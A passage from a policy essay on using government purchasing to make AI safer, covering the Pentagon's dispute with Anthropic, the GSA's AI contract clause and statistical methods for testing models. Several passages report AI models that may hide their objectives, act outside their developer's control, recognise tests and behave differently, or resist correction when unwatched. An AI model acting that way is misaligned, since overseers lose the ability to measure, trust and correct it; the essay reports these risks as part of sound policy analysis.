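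Private builders used the standard more in cities with a rule, and more local professionals trained in it. Environmentally minded residents might explain both the rule and the private buildings. But the result held when Simcoe and Toffel used instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to separate the rule's effect from local tastes. They argue that a new standard needs architects, suppliers and builders to invest together, and that public projects give them a reason to start.

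The closest equivalent in AI would be independent testing. If agencies paid for safety tests, more people would learn to run them, and private customers could hire the same testers even if a developer made a separate version of its product for the government.

In *Does Green Public Procurement Trigger Environmental Innovations?*, Krieger and Zipperer (2022) matched records of public contracts to data on firms' innovations and compared how firms changed after winning contracts with environmental criteria. Winning such a contract raised a firm's probability of introducing a greener product by an average of 20 percentage points. Small and medium-sized firms accounted for the effect. They found no evidence that winners adopted greener production methods.

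Both limits matter for AI. The leading developers are so large that a contract that would greatly increase a small firm's annual revenue barely changes theirs. AI safety also depends on how a company trains, tests and guards its models, which is closer to a production process than to a feature of the finished product.

However, a purchasing condition can change how a company works internally. For decades, US government contractors had to follow affirmative action rules in their hiring, until President Trump ended the requirement in 2025. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Conrad Miller (2017) estimated the rules' effect using the dates when they began and stopped applying to each workplace. In the five years after a workplace first came under the rules, the black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising at a similar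 pace after the rules stopped applying, which Miller attributes partly to better methods of screening applicants.

The affirmative action rules named the practice the government wanted to change and covered the contractor's whole workforce. Green contracts more often describe what the government is buying, which probably explains why Krieger and Zipperer found new products but no new processes. An agency that cares about a developer's internal safety work would have to ask about that work directly.

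A well-known safety purchase gives weaker evidence. In the mid-1980s the GSA ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver airbags, when American carmakers sold hardly any cars with them. Ford later offered airbags to the public. But in 1984 the Transportation Department had also told carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts, so Ford had a reason to develop airbags even without the GSA's order.

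### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The hardest test of a government's buying power over an AI developer began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to accept a term allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a human making the decision.

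Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

The two met on 24 February, and Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

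Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and the Pentagon then told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

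The Pentagon had a serious argument. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that the department would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces real uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no rebuttal.

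The dispute gives mixed evidence of the government's leverage as a buyer. Ordinary negotiation had already removed most of Anthropic's restrictions, but the government's threats then failed to remove the last two, even though Anthropic thought it might lose billions of dollars. The company could probably afford to refuse because its private sales were growing so fast. A developer with weaker sales, or less commitment to those two restrictions, might have given way.

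The dispute is a less direct test of whether purchasing can change what developers make. Anthropic's limits were contract terms, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. If it had given way completely, the contract would have changed, possibly without any change to the model.

Money would also be more likely to overcome a developer's objections if the government were asking for more safety. Anthropic refused on principle, whereas a developer that objected to extra tests would mostly be worried about cost and delay.

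Anthropic lost business by keeping a safety limit, and OpenAI won a contract the same day. Other developers could conclude that keeping safety limits would lose them business too. This resembles the two-developer race, in which the cautious developer loses ground to its rival. Thirty-eight people working in AI told the court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

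### What the courts allowed

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws about excluding suppliers. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand.

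Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. But the older of the two laws lets the Pentagon exclude a company only from certain sensitive systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons. The Pentagon cannot use that law to forbid other agencies to buy from the company, or to tell contractors to stop all dealings with it. By the same reasoning, a government probably could not use that law to enforce a safety rule through a general boycott.

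The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and in April refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict.

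On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority emphasized how unpredictable AI is. One of them called AI "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

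That concern applies to every large AI model. In the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the only difference left was its distrust of the company. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon will have wide freedom to exclude developers it doesn't trust. Those could include a careless developer or a cautious one that insists on limits.

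On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling has set aside the wider bans.

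The government has not been united. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A buyer that needs the best model available also finds it hard to boycott the company that makes it. According to news reports that Lin cites, in April NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

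### Whether a purchasing rule has changed a model

Claude Gov is the clearest documented case of a developer changing a model for a public buyer. In a smaller case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used commercial Claude in 2025 and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners until staff could use the model for their work. Both changes were made to meet a customer's needs rather than a general purchasing rule, and both loosened the model's limits. Cases in which a developer made its general model safer to win a public contract are hard to find.

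In July 2025 Trump tried to use purchasing to change how models behave, ordering agencies to buy only AI models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The GSA drafted a contract clause to carry out the order and took two rounds of public comments. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA had removed the phrase from most of the text by the time it issued the clause in autumn 2026. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. So in this case suppliers and other critics changed the rule. The order may still have influenced models in ways that developers did not announce.

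### Risks that arise before a sale

Purchasing conditions mostly apply to products a developer sells, but much of the danger from AI arises before the sale. In Gan's model, the risk comes from capability research, not from serving customers. The testing incidents that led to one clause of the White House Accord also began inside the companies.

Anthropic describes the same problem in its prospectus for investors. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that if the models misbehaved in that work, they could introduce flaws into the training of future models or operate outside the company's control. Anthropic also warns that it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they have become better at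 hiding their objectives. An agency that tests only the model it receives would learn little about these risks.

The government could use a contract to ask about a developer's internal work, as it did under the affirmative action rules. A developer might readily agree to share audit results or describe how it monitors the AI agents that write its code, since it should already have that information. Slowing down would cost it much more. If a delay cost Anthropic a tenth of one month's sales, the company would lose about $570 million, more than it expected to earn from the entire public sector in a year.

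## Write quality and ethics conditions into the contract

The GSA spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for federal AI contracts. The law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), called the first draft the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what a federal contractor owes the government when it supplies AI. Most of the text protects government data, a smaller part deals with AI quality, and none of the text limits how fast a developer works.

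The GSA published drafts of the clause in March and June and issued it at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations for a whole class of contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) explains that purchasing officers may use a class deviation immediately and must use it from a set date, which for the AI clause was 19 October. The deviation stays in force until the GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation.

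### The White House memoranda behind the clause

The clause builds on three memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget. M-25-21, from April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment before using it. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it and give people a way to appeal.

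M-25-22, issued the same day, tells agencies buying AI to avoid depending on one supplier and to prefer American products. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data unless the agency consents. M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out President Trump's order on "unbiased AI principles" and tells agencies to obtain basic documents about each language model they buy, such as a summary of its known limits.

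These memoranda bind agencies but not companies, so agencies need contracts to pass the duties on to suppliers. For instance, an agency can't assess the impact of a model it knows nothing about, so the March draft required suppliers to provide the information needed for the assessment.

The clause changed considerably between versions:

| | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|
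| **AI covered** | Any kind | Language models that process government data | Language models the government buys and uses with its data |
| **Foreign AI** | Banned | Screened for foreign control | Screened for foreign control, with an exception for fully open models |
| **Who has duties** | The contractor, who answers for every provider | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | The contractor and subcontractors that handle government data |
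| **Political neutrality** | Required | Required | No longer required, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| **Contractor's bill for removing a failed system** | Reasonable costs | Capped | At most 25% of the affected order |

### Scope and definitions

A broad definition of AI is hard for suppliers to avoid, but one set of terms rarely suits both a chatbot and software that sorts photographs. The March draft applied to "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general. The June version focused on large language models, which generate text in response to prompts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The issued clause applies only if the language model is also a material feature of what the government is buying, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language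 of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

A statistical model that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud therefore falls outside the clause, although it could affect someone's income far more than a chatbot that summarises meetings. The budget office's "high-impact" category would cover the scoring model because that category depends on what agencies use a system for. But officials have to judge every use separately, and an agency in a hurry has a reason to decide that its system is low-impact. Defining scope by technology protects data reasonably well, but it protects people from poor decisions rather poorly.

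The issued clause also excludes AI that a contractor uses only for its own work, unless the purchasing officer identifies a tool that it should cover. This exempts a construction firm that drafts emails with a chatbot, but also an AI developer whose agents write code and carry out research. Anthropic has warned investors about that kind of internal work. An officer who wanted to know about those agents would have to add a condition specifically for them.

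### Disclosure of the model and its suppliers

A company can sell an agency a product that runs on another company's model. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the official text of the March draft, gave a contractor 30 days after winning the contract to name every AI system it used. The contractor also had to report whether anyone had modified a system to meet rules other than US federal ones, presumably including the European Union's. Disclosure takes little effort, and an agency can hardly enforce any other condition without it. But disclosure after the award doesn't help the agency choose between bids, so a buyer who cares about quality should ask earlier, as the draft allowed.

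Deciding which company is responsible for the model caused more trouble. Government contracts often contain flowdown terms, which a contractor must pass on to its own suppliers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, note that the June draft extended these terms to the whole supply chain, including companies with no government contract.

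Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that many of the more than 75 comments on that draft objected to it. Nvidia worried about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The publisher of such a model may never see government data or know that an agency uses the model, so the publisher can't promise to protect the data. Agencies would then lose access to the model.

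Palantir, whose customers use its platform to run other companies' models, had the opposite complaint. It said it was irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked the GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. Microsoft was also concerned about its role in supplying other companies' models. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the clause to cover only developers, plus service providers that build and run custom systems for the government.

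Each objection has some force, but accepting all of them would leave very few companies responsible for anything. The publisher would be exempt because it never handles the data, and the platform because it didn't train the model.

The GSA mostly adopted Nvidia's principle that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that subcontractors now have duties only if they handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must make its "best efforts" to vet subcontractors.

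That principle suits privacy better than it suits AI quality. Whether a model invents facts depends largely on how its developer trained it, regardless of where the data goes. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), which came from firms that sell to the government, argues in a passage Will quotes that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control". But a platform company does control which models it offers and how thoroughly it tests them, so a contract could hold it responsible for those choices without making it guarantee another company's training.

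### Rights over government data

The March draft gave the government ownership of everything its staff typed into a system and everything the system produced. Suppliers could not use this data to train or otherwise improve a model. They had to limit and log any human access to it, keep it apart from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended.

Records of how officials use AI can also be sensitive. A thousand questions about a port might reveal a planned operation, even if any one of them reveals little. Will reports that Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, proposed a test at a public session in July. Its criteria are whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether someone could work this out from many records even if no single record revealed it. The issued clause contains a very similar definition.

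Strict data rights make it harder to improve quality, because a developer needs examples of failure to fix a model. Under the March draft, if a caseworker reported a dangerous answer and the report contained government data, the developer could not use it to improve the product unless the officer authorised an exception in writing. A better default might be for the agency to remove confidential details from the report and send it to the developer, with permission to use it for safety work.

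The March draft also reserved custom versions of a model for the government's exclusive use. That makes sense for a version trained on military records. But if an agency paid a developer to make a model more reliable, other customers wouldn't get the improvement, and improvements that reach other customers are the main reason to expect a small buyer to matter. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed changes in the June draft that preserved contractors' intellectual property.

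Another term in the March draft required suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats and to avoid technology that would tie agencies to one company. An agency that can switch suppliers is in a better position to insist on other conditions, although the term itself has no direct effect on how a model behaves.

### Testing evidence

A buyer can rely on the supplier's tests, run its own or pay an independent tester. The March draft combined the first two. On request, a contractor had to provide existing documents about how its system makes decisions, its known biases and limits, and how well it performs. Asking only for existing documents kept suppliers' costs down, because they didn't have to run new tests for the government. But a developer that had never tested for a problem would have had no test results to provide.

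The government could also run its own automated tests on the working system at any time and keep the questions secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but it also makes a bad test harder to challenge, since the supplier may learn that its model failed without learning why. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing the pass mark and what the test measures, but not the questions.

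The March list of documents didn't mention independent audits or tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. An agency could still have asked for them under a general provision on risks. Since the White House Accord now commits six companies to external audits, a contract could list the audit report as a required document.

### Notice of incidents and model changes

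The March draft gave suppliers 72 hours to report a confirmed or suspected security incident. It took its definition of an incident from a cybersecurity law about threats to information and computer systems. If a model told a nurse the wrong dose without endangering any data, the supplier might not have to report it. A condition meant to improve quality needs its own list of reportable failures, such as answers that cause injury or actions an AI agent takes without permission.

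AI developers also change their models after a sale. The issued clause gives a supplier seven days to tell the government about a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. In the March draft, the seven days started when the supplier identified the change, so an agency could use a worse model for some time before hearing about it.

Advance notice would give the agency time to test the new version. But it would delay urgent repairs, so a contract could exempt security fixes from the notice requirement. The March draft asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to provide 30 days of access to a major new version before withdrawing the old one. This gives agencies time to compare the two. It does not slow the race between developers, because a developer can release the new version to everyone else on the first day.

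### Permitted uses

The March draft appeared shortly after the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on military use. It gave the government a licence to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It barred systems from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's own discretionary policies, but did not require suppliers to retrain their models.

The best argument for this is democratic, since legislators and courts decide what a government may do, and a company that sells it software has no public mandate to add further limits. But a developer often knows better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a model may not be good enough for a lawful use. The draft did not distinguish a supplier's moral objection from a warning that the product doesn't work.

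Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes how the GSA substantially revised the clause in June after industry objected, and the revised version narrowed the licence. An agency writing its own contract could list its planned uses and have the supplier state, before the sale, which of them the model will refuse or handle badly. Both sides would then argue about refusals before anyone depended on the system.

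### Remedies

In his 2025 order, Trump told agencies that ended a contract over a supplier's breach to charge the supplier for removing the model. The March draft therefore made contractors liable for those costs if they failed to follow the unbiased AI principles, but did not mention removal costs for a model that was unsafe in other ways. The June draft capped this liability and gave contractors a chance to correct a fault before losing the contract.

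The issued clause sets the cap at 25 percent of the affected order. The supplier would owe at most $250,000 on a $1 million order, and at most 25 cents on one of the $1 trial deals that AI developers offered agencies in 2025.

A bigger threat to suppliers is that the government can now suspend use of a model "at any time". In June it could suspend use only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. Immediate suspension is valuable when a model starts behaving dangerously. But an agency whose staff rely on the model also disrupts its own work by switching it off, so it will probably hesitate over smaller failures. In other fields, buyers often deal with smaller failures by withholding part of the payment until the supplier meets an agreed standard. This would work for AI too if the agency were paying more than a token price.

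### European model clauses and Canadian impact assessments

A group of procurement experts supported by the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for AI in March 2025. Public bodies can choose to attach them to their contracts. The full version is for high-risk systems, which face the strictest product rules in the EU's AI Act, and a lighter version is for other systems.

The European clauses start from the system's intended purpose, which the buyer and supplier describe in an annex. The supplier must then manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records, allow human oversight and reach agreed levels of accuracy. It must also help the public body explain an individual decision to the person it affects, so a rejected applicant could learn which facts counted against them. The March GSA draft gave officials a summary of the system's steps but didn't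 provide any explanation to the applicant.

The model text comes much closer to a contract for AI quality than the GSA's clause does, but it leaves important blanks for the buyer to fill in. A buyer that writes a vague purpose or a low accuracy figure in the annex will get a weak contract that looks thorough. The clauses also leave payment and liability to the main agreement.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a government department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using a system that makes or supports decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, the decision and the people affected. The score from the answers places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The department must publish the results of the assessment.

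A purchasing clause doesn't settle whether the government should use AI for a task at all. Canada requires departments to consider this by completing a questionnaire, ideally before they pay for anything and at the latest before they start using the system. The same directive requires departments to keep the right to test proprietary systems, so it also affects the contract. The questionnaire's main weakness is that departments score their own projects and can avoid stricter rules by answering optimistically.

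### Turning a value into a requirement

Naudé and Dimitri wanted public buyers to shape the values built into AI and pointed to a method called value sensitive design. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington began developing it in the 1990s. Designers first work out whom a system affects, including people who never use it, and which values are at stake. They study what those people need, then examine which technical features would help or hinder. They usually go back and forth between these steps.

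The philosopher Ibo van de Poel later described how to move from a value to a norm to a design requirement. A buyer who wants an honest benefits assistant could write "the system must be honest" into the contract, but neither side could tell whether a particular model complied.

Suppose the agency learns from claimants that wrong answers about eligibility do the most harm, because people who are told they don't qualify never apply. Staff also say that the published rules leave some cases open. The norm could then be that the assistant tells claimants when the rules don't settle their case and refers them to a person.

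For the requirement, the agency could write 400 test questions, of which the rules answer 300 and leave 100 open. With invented pass marks, the contract might require the assistant to:

- recognise at least 95 of the 100 open cases and refer them to staff;
- answer at least 285 of the other 300 correctly;
- refer no more than 9 of those 300 to staff.

Without the last two conditions, an assistant that referred everyone to staff would pass. A lower limit on unnecessary referrals protects the staff's time but may lead the model to guess, so an agency with more caseworkers could reasonably choose different numbers.

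The GSA clause requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have a model acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete, but it doesn't specify a test for this. The clause has to be general because it covers thousands of possible purchases. An agency placing an order could add a test like this one.

Value sensitive design doesn't determine which values should take priority, and the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits criticised it in *What Values in Design?* (2011) for lacking an ethical theory that could. A government could follow every step and still consult only people who agree with it.

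### Partisan conditions

A public buyer can write partisan values into a contract as easily as good ones, as the "unbiased AI principles" show. The March draft required models to be truthful and politically neutral, and barred suppliers from favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". This rule is not very neutral, because its only example of dogma comes from one side of politics. Suppliers would also struggle to test whether a model complies, since one official could see a history answer that mentions discrimination as plain fact and another could see it as dogma.

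Defenders of quality conditions can reply that open rulemaking and narrow, testable terms make this kind of abuse harder. The GSA's two rounds of comments offer some support for this. Civil liberties groups and large technology companies criticized the principles, for different reasons, and the GSA removed the neutrality rule. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that the shorter version would have "significantly fewer harmful effects".

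But the GSA was still bound by a presidential order, so suppliers must still provide documents tied to the unbiased AI principles on request, although the clause no longer lists the principles. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause doesn't define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could refuse to work with a company by labeling content ideological.

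Vague terms are more dangerous when the agency also has strong powers. An agency that could test for undefined content, keep its questions secret and suspend a model at any time could drop a supplier for political reasons and call it quality control. Under the benefits test, it would have to show that the assistant missed more than five of the open cases. Officials could still choose slanted questions, so an outside body should be able to check them.

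Open rulemaking also depends on suppliers being willing to complain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that September's ruling for the Pentagon could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with it. The process could also be easier to follow. Koses told the public that the GSA did not expect to mark up the changes in its rewritten regulations, and encouraged readers to compare the versions with AI.

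### Excluding suppliers

An exclusion rule bars a supplier or product from public contracts regardless of price or quality. The GSA's March draft banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. It would have shut out French and Canadian models along with Chinese ones, and possibly American products containing a small piece of foreign open-source code. In June the GSA replaced the ban with criteria for foreign control.

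Under the issued clause, contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control terms down when they use a fully open model, whose code and training data anyone can inspect. Most leading open models, including the Chinese ones, don't qualify for this exception because their makers publish only the weights.

An agency can run a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers without sending any data to China. The stronger security reasons for a government to exclude Chinese models are that the developer may have trained in hidden faults, which are hard to find from the weights alone, and that users may come to depend on a rival country for new versions. These worries justify caution where a failure would be serious, such as in a power grid, but are a weaker reason to stop a contractor from summarising public documents with a Chinese model.

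More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and OpenAI, warned in a July letter against treating closed models as automatically safer, because closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't see. The companies argued that open models help customers avoid depending on one provider. American open models could offer the same protection if they were good enough.

Excluding suppliers by country also gives up the buyer's influence over them. A Chinese developer that can't win a contract has no reason to meet the contract's safety conditions, while a careless American developer faces one fewer competitor. Excluding suppliers for their conduct keeps the incentive to meet those conditions. The GSA's regulations already allow it to bar contractors for serious or repeated failures, and a company facing a ban normally has 30 days to respond. Under those rules, the GSA could bar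 a developer that concealed a dangerous fault, wherever it was based, and a developer that fixed its faults could become eligible again.

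## Test whether the supplier has met the conditions

A contract condition can improve an AI system only if the agency can tell whether the supplier has met it. That takes six steps:

1. Turn each condition into something staff can count, such as wrong answers per hundred questions.
2. Set a pass mark and decide how sure the agency wants to be that a passing system deserves to pass.
3. Test the system before signing the contract, with questions the supplier hasn't seen.
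4. Test it again when the model changes.
5. Check a sample of the system's real work.
6. Apply the remedies in the contract if the system falls short.

One of the pass marks for the benefits assistant in the previous section requires it to recognise at least 95 of 100 cases that the published rules leave open. An assistant that recognises 95 percent of such cases in the long run would pass only 62 percent of the time, because some sets of questions suit it better than others. One that recognises 90 percent would pass 6 percent of the time. So the agency also has to decide how often it is willing to pass a bad system or fail a good one.

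### How many test cases an agency needs

Suppose the agency adds a stricter condition, that the assistant wrongly turns away fewer than 1 percent of the eligible people who ask it for help. If it makes this mistake exactly 1 percent of the time, its chance of handling n test cases without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of n. That chance drops below 5 percent at 299 cases. So if the assistant handles 299 cases without a mistake, the agency can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 percent.

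Allowing no mistakes is hard on good suppliers. A larger test that allows a few mistakes treats them more fairly:

| Test cases | Mistakes allowed | Chance of passing if the system fails 1% of the time | If it fails 0.5% of the time | If it fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **299** | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| **1,000** | 4 | 3% | 44% | Over 99% |
| **3,000** | 20 | 3% | 92% | Over 99% |

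All three tests are about equally good at stopping a system that is at the limit. The extra cases mainly make good suppliers less likely to fail by chance, which matters if failing costs them money.

These figures assume that the test cases resemble the ones claimants will bring. Asking 30 questions ten times each does not count as 300 cases, because it leaves the other questions claimants might ask untested. A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in one group. If a tenth of claimants write in Spanish and the assistant fails 8 percent of them but only 0.1 percent of everyone else, its overall failure rate is still below 1 percent. The agency would need a separate test of at least 299 cases for each group it wants to protect.

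This kind of testing can't rule out rare disasters. To show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 cases, an agency would need to test about 300,000 cases without a failure. The agency would do better to limit the damage a failure can cause, for instance by having a person approve every refusal of benefits.

Grading thousands of answers takes time, so evaluators often have another AI model do it. Suppose this judge catches 90 percent of wrong answers but also flags 2 percent of correct ones. An assistant that actually fails 1 percent of the time would appear to fail 2.9 percent of the time. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this by having people grade a small sample to estimate the judge's error rates. They then make the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.

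With a limit as low as 1 percent, the sample can't be very small. If the judge wrongly flagged 2 of 100 correct answers, the formula would let an assistant pass only if the judge flagged fewer than 0.6 percent of its answers. Even a flawless assistant would probably fail, since the judge would flag about 2 percent of its answers by mistake.

Staff could instead check every answer the judge flags. That removes the false alarms but doesn't find the mistakes the judge misses. If the judge catches only half of all mistakes, the agency needs 598 clean cases instead of 299.

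### High scores and consistent answers

Most published scores show how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could be right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for most people and come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the same five averaged 86 percent.

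A model that makes independent mistakes 1 percent of the time has only an 85 percent chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they would be in an ordinary office, because its makers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. An agency should still include reworded and repeated questions in its test, because two claimants in the same position should get the same answer however they word the question.

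Kelly and colleagues also found that people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models made more mistakes when counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. An agency that tests only what its own staff find difficult could therefore miss the model's weaknesses. A benefits assistant, for example, might need more testing on photographs of payslips than on the eligibility rules.

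### What a model update does to the evidence

If the supplier replaces the model halfway through the contract, the 299 clean cases come from a system the agency no longer uses. If the agency then tests 50 cases on the new version and finds no mistakes, it can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 5.8 percent.

Repeating the 299-case test after every update would also make a good assistant likely to fail at some point. With monthly updates and fresh questions each time, an assistant that fails one case in a thousand, a tenth of the rate the contract allows, would have a 97 percent chance of failing at least one of the year's 12 tests. The larger tests in the table mostly avoid this problem.

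An agency may not know that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Only five documented a way for customers to stay on a fixed version, and none let an outsider verify that it was serving the model described in its safety report. DeepSeek used one model name for ten documented releases over 19 months. Six of the nine also had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it, so an agency needs written permission to test.

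The GSA clause requires the supplier to give notice of changes that materially weaken a model, but the supplier decides which changes qualify. Abraham and Bucknall propose more specific triggers. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, while a smaller shift in behaviour would require updated documents. The supplier would also have to disclose any change to the parts around the model, such as its standing instructions or safety filters. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as examples.

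Customers can check for some model changes themselves. Some services provide the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these can reveal even a single step of extra training. An agency can use this method to decide when to retest a model, but not to determine whether the model has become worse.

The agency can put the same questions to the old and new versions of the model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing the old version with itself, since a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. When Kaplan trained two small models on harmful advice, the change in their behaviour was concentrated in a few areas, and an overall score would have missed it.

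One of the two models can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved normally even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, it behaved worse as the harmful share grew. Agencies may turn reasoning down to save money, so they should test the settings they use and repeat the test if they change them.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave records of tests and of real use to 12 models. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each commercial model family, the newest version was the best at this.

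A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently during one. In Kaplan's experiment, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

The best protection for a benefits assistant is to check real conversations. If staff reviewed five randomly chosen conversations each working day, they would reach 299 in about three months. These checks also catch problems the test questions didn't anticipate, although staff might miss a wrong answer unless they look into the claimant's circumstances.

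An agency can measure accuracy, consistency and needless refusals fairly well when it knows the right answers. It can't reliably determine how a model would behave in untested situations, or whether the model would resist correction when nothing indicated that it was being monitored. Long tasks by AI agents are harder to test than single answers because one early mistake can affect everything that follows. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

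### How public buyers check AI in practice

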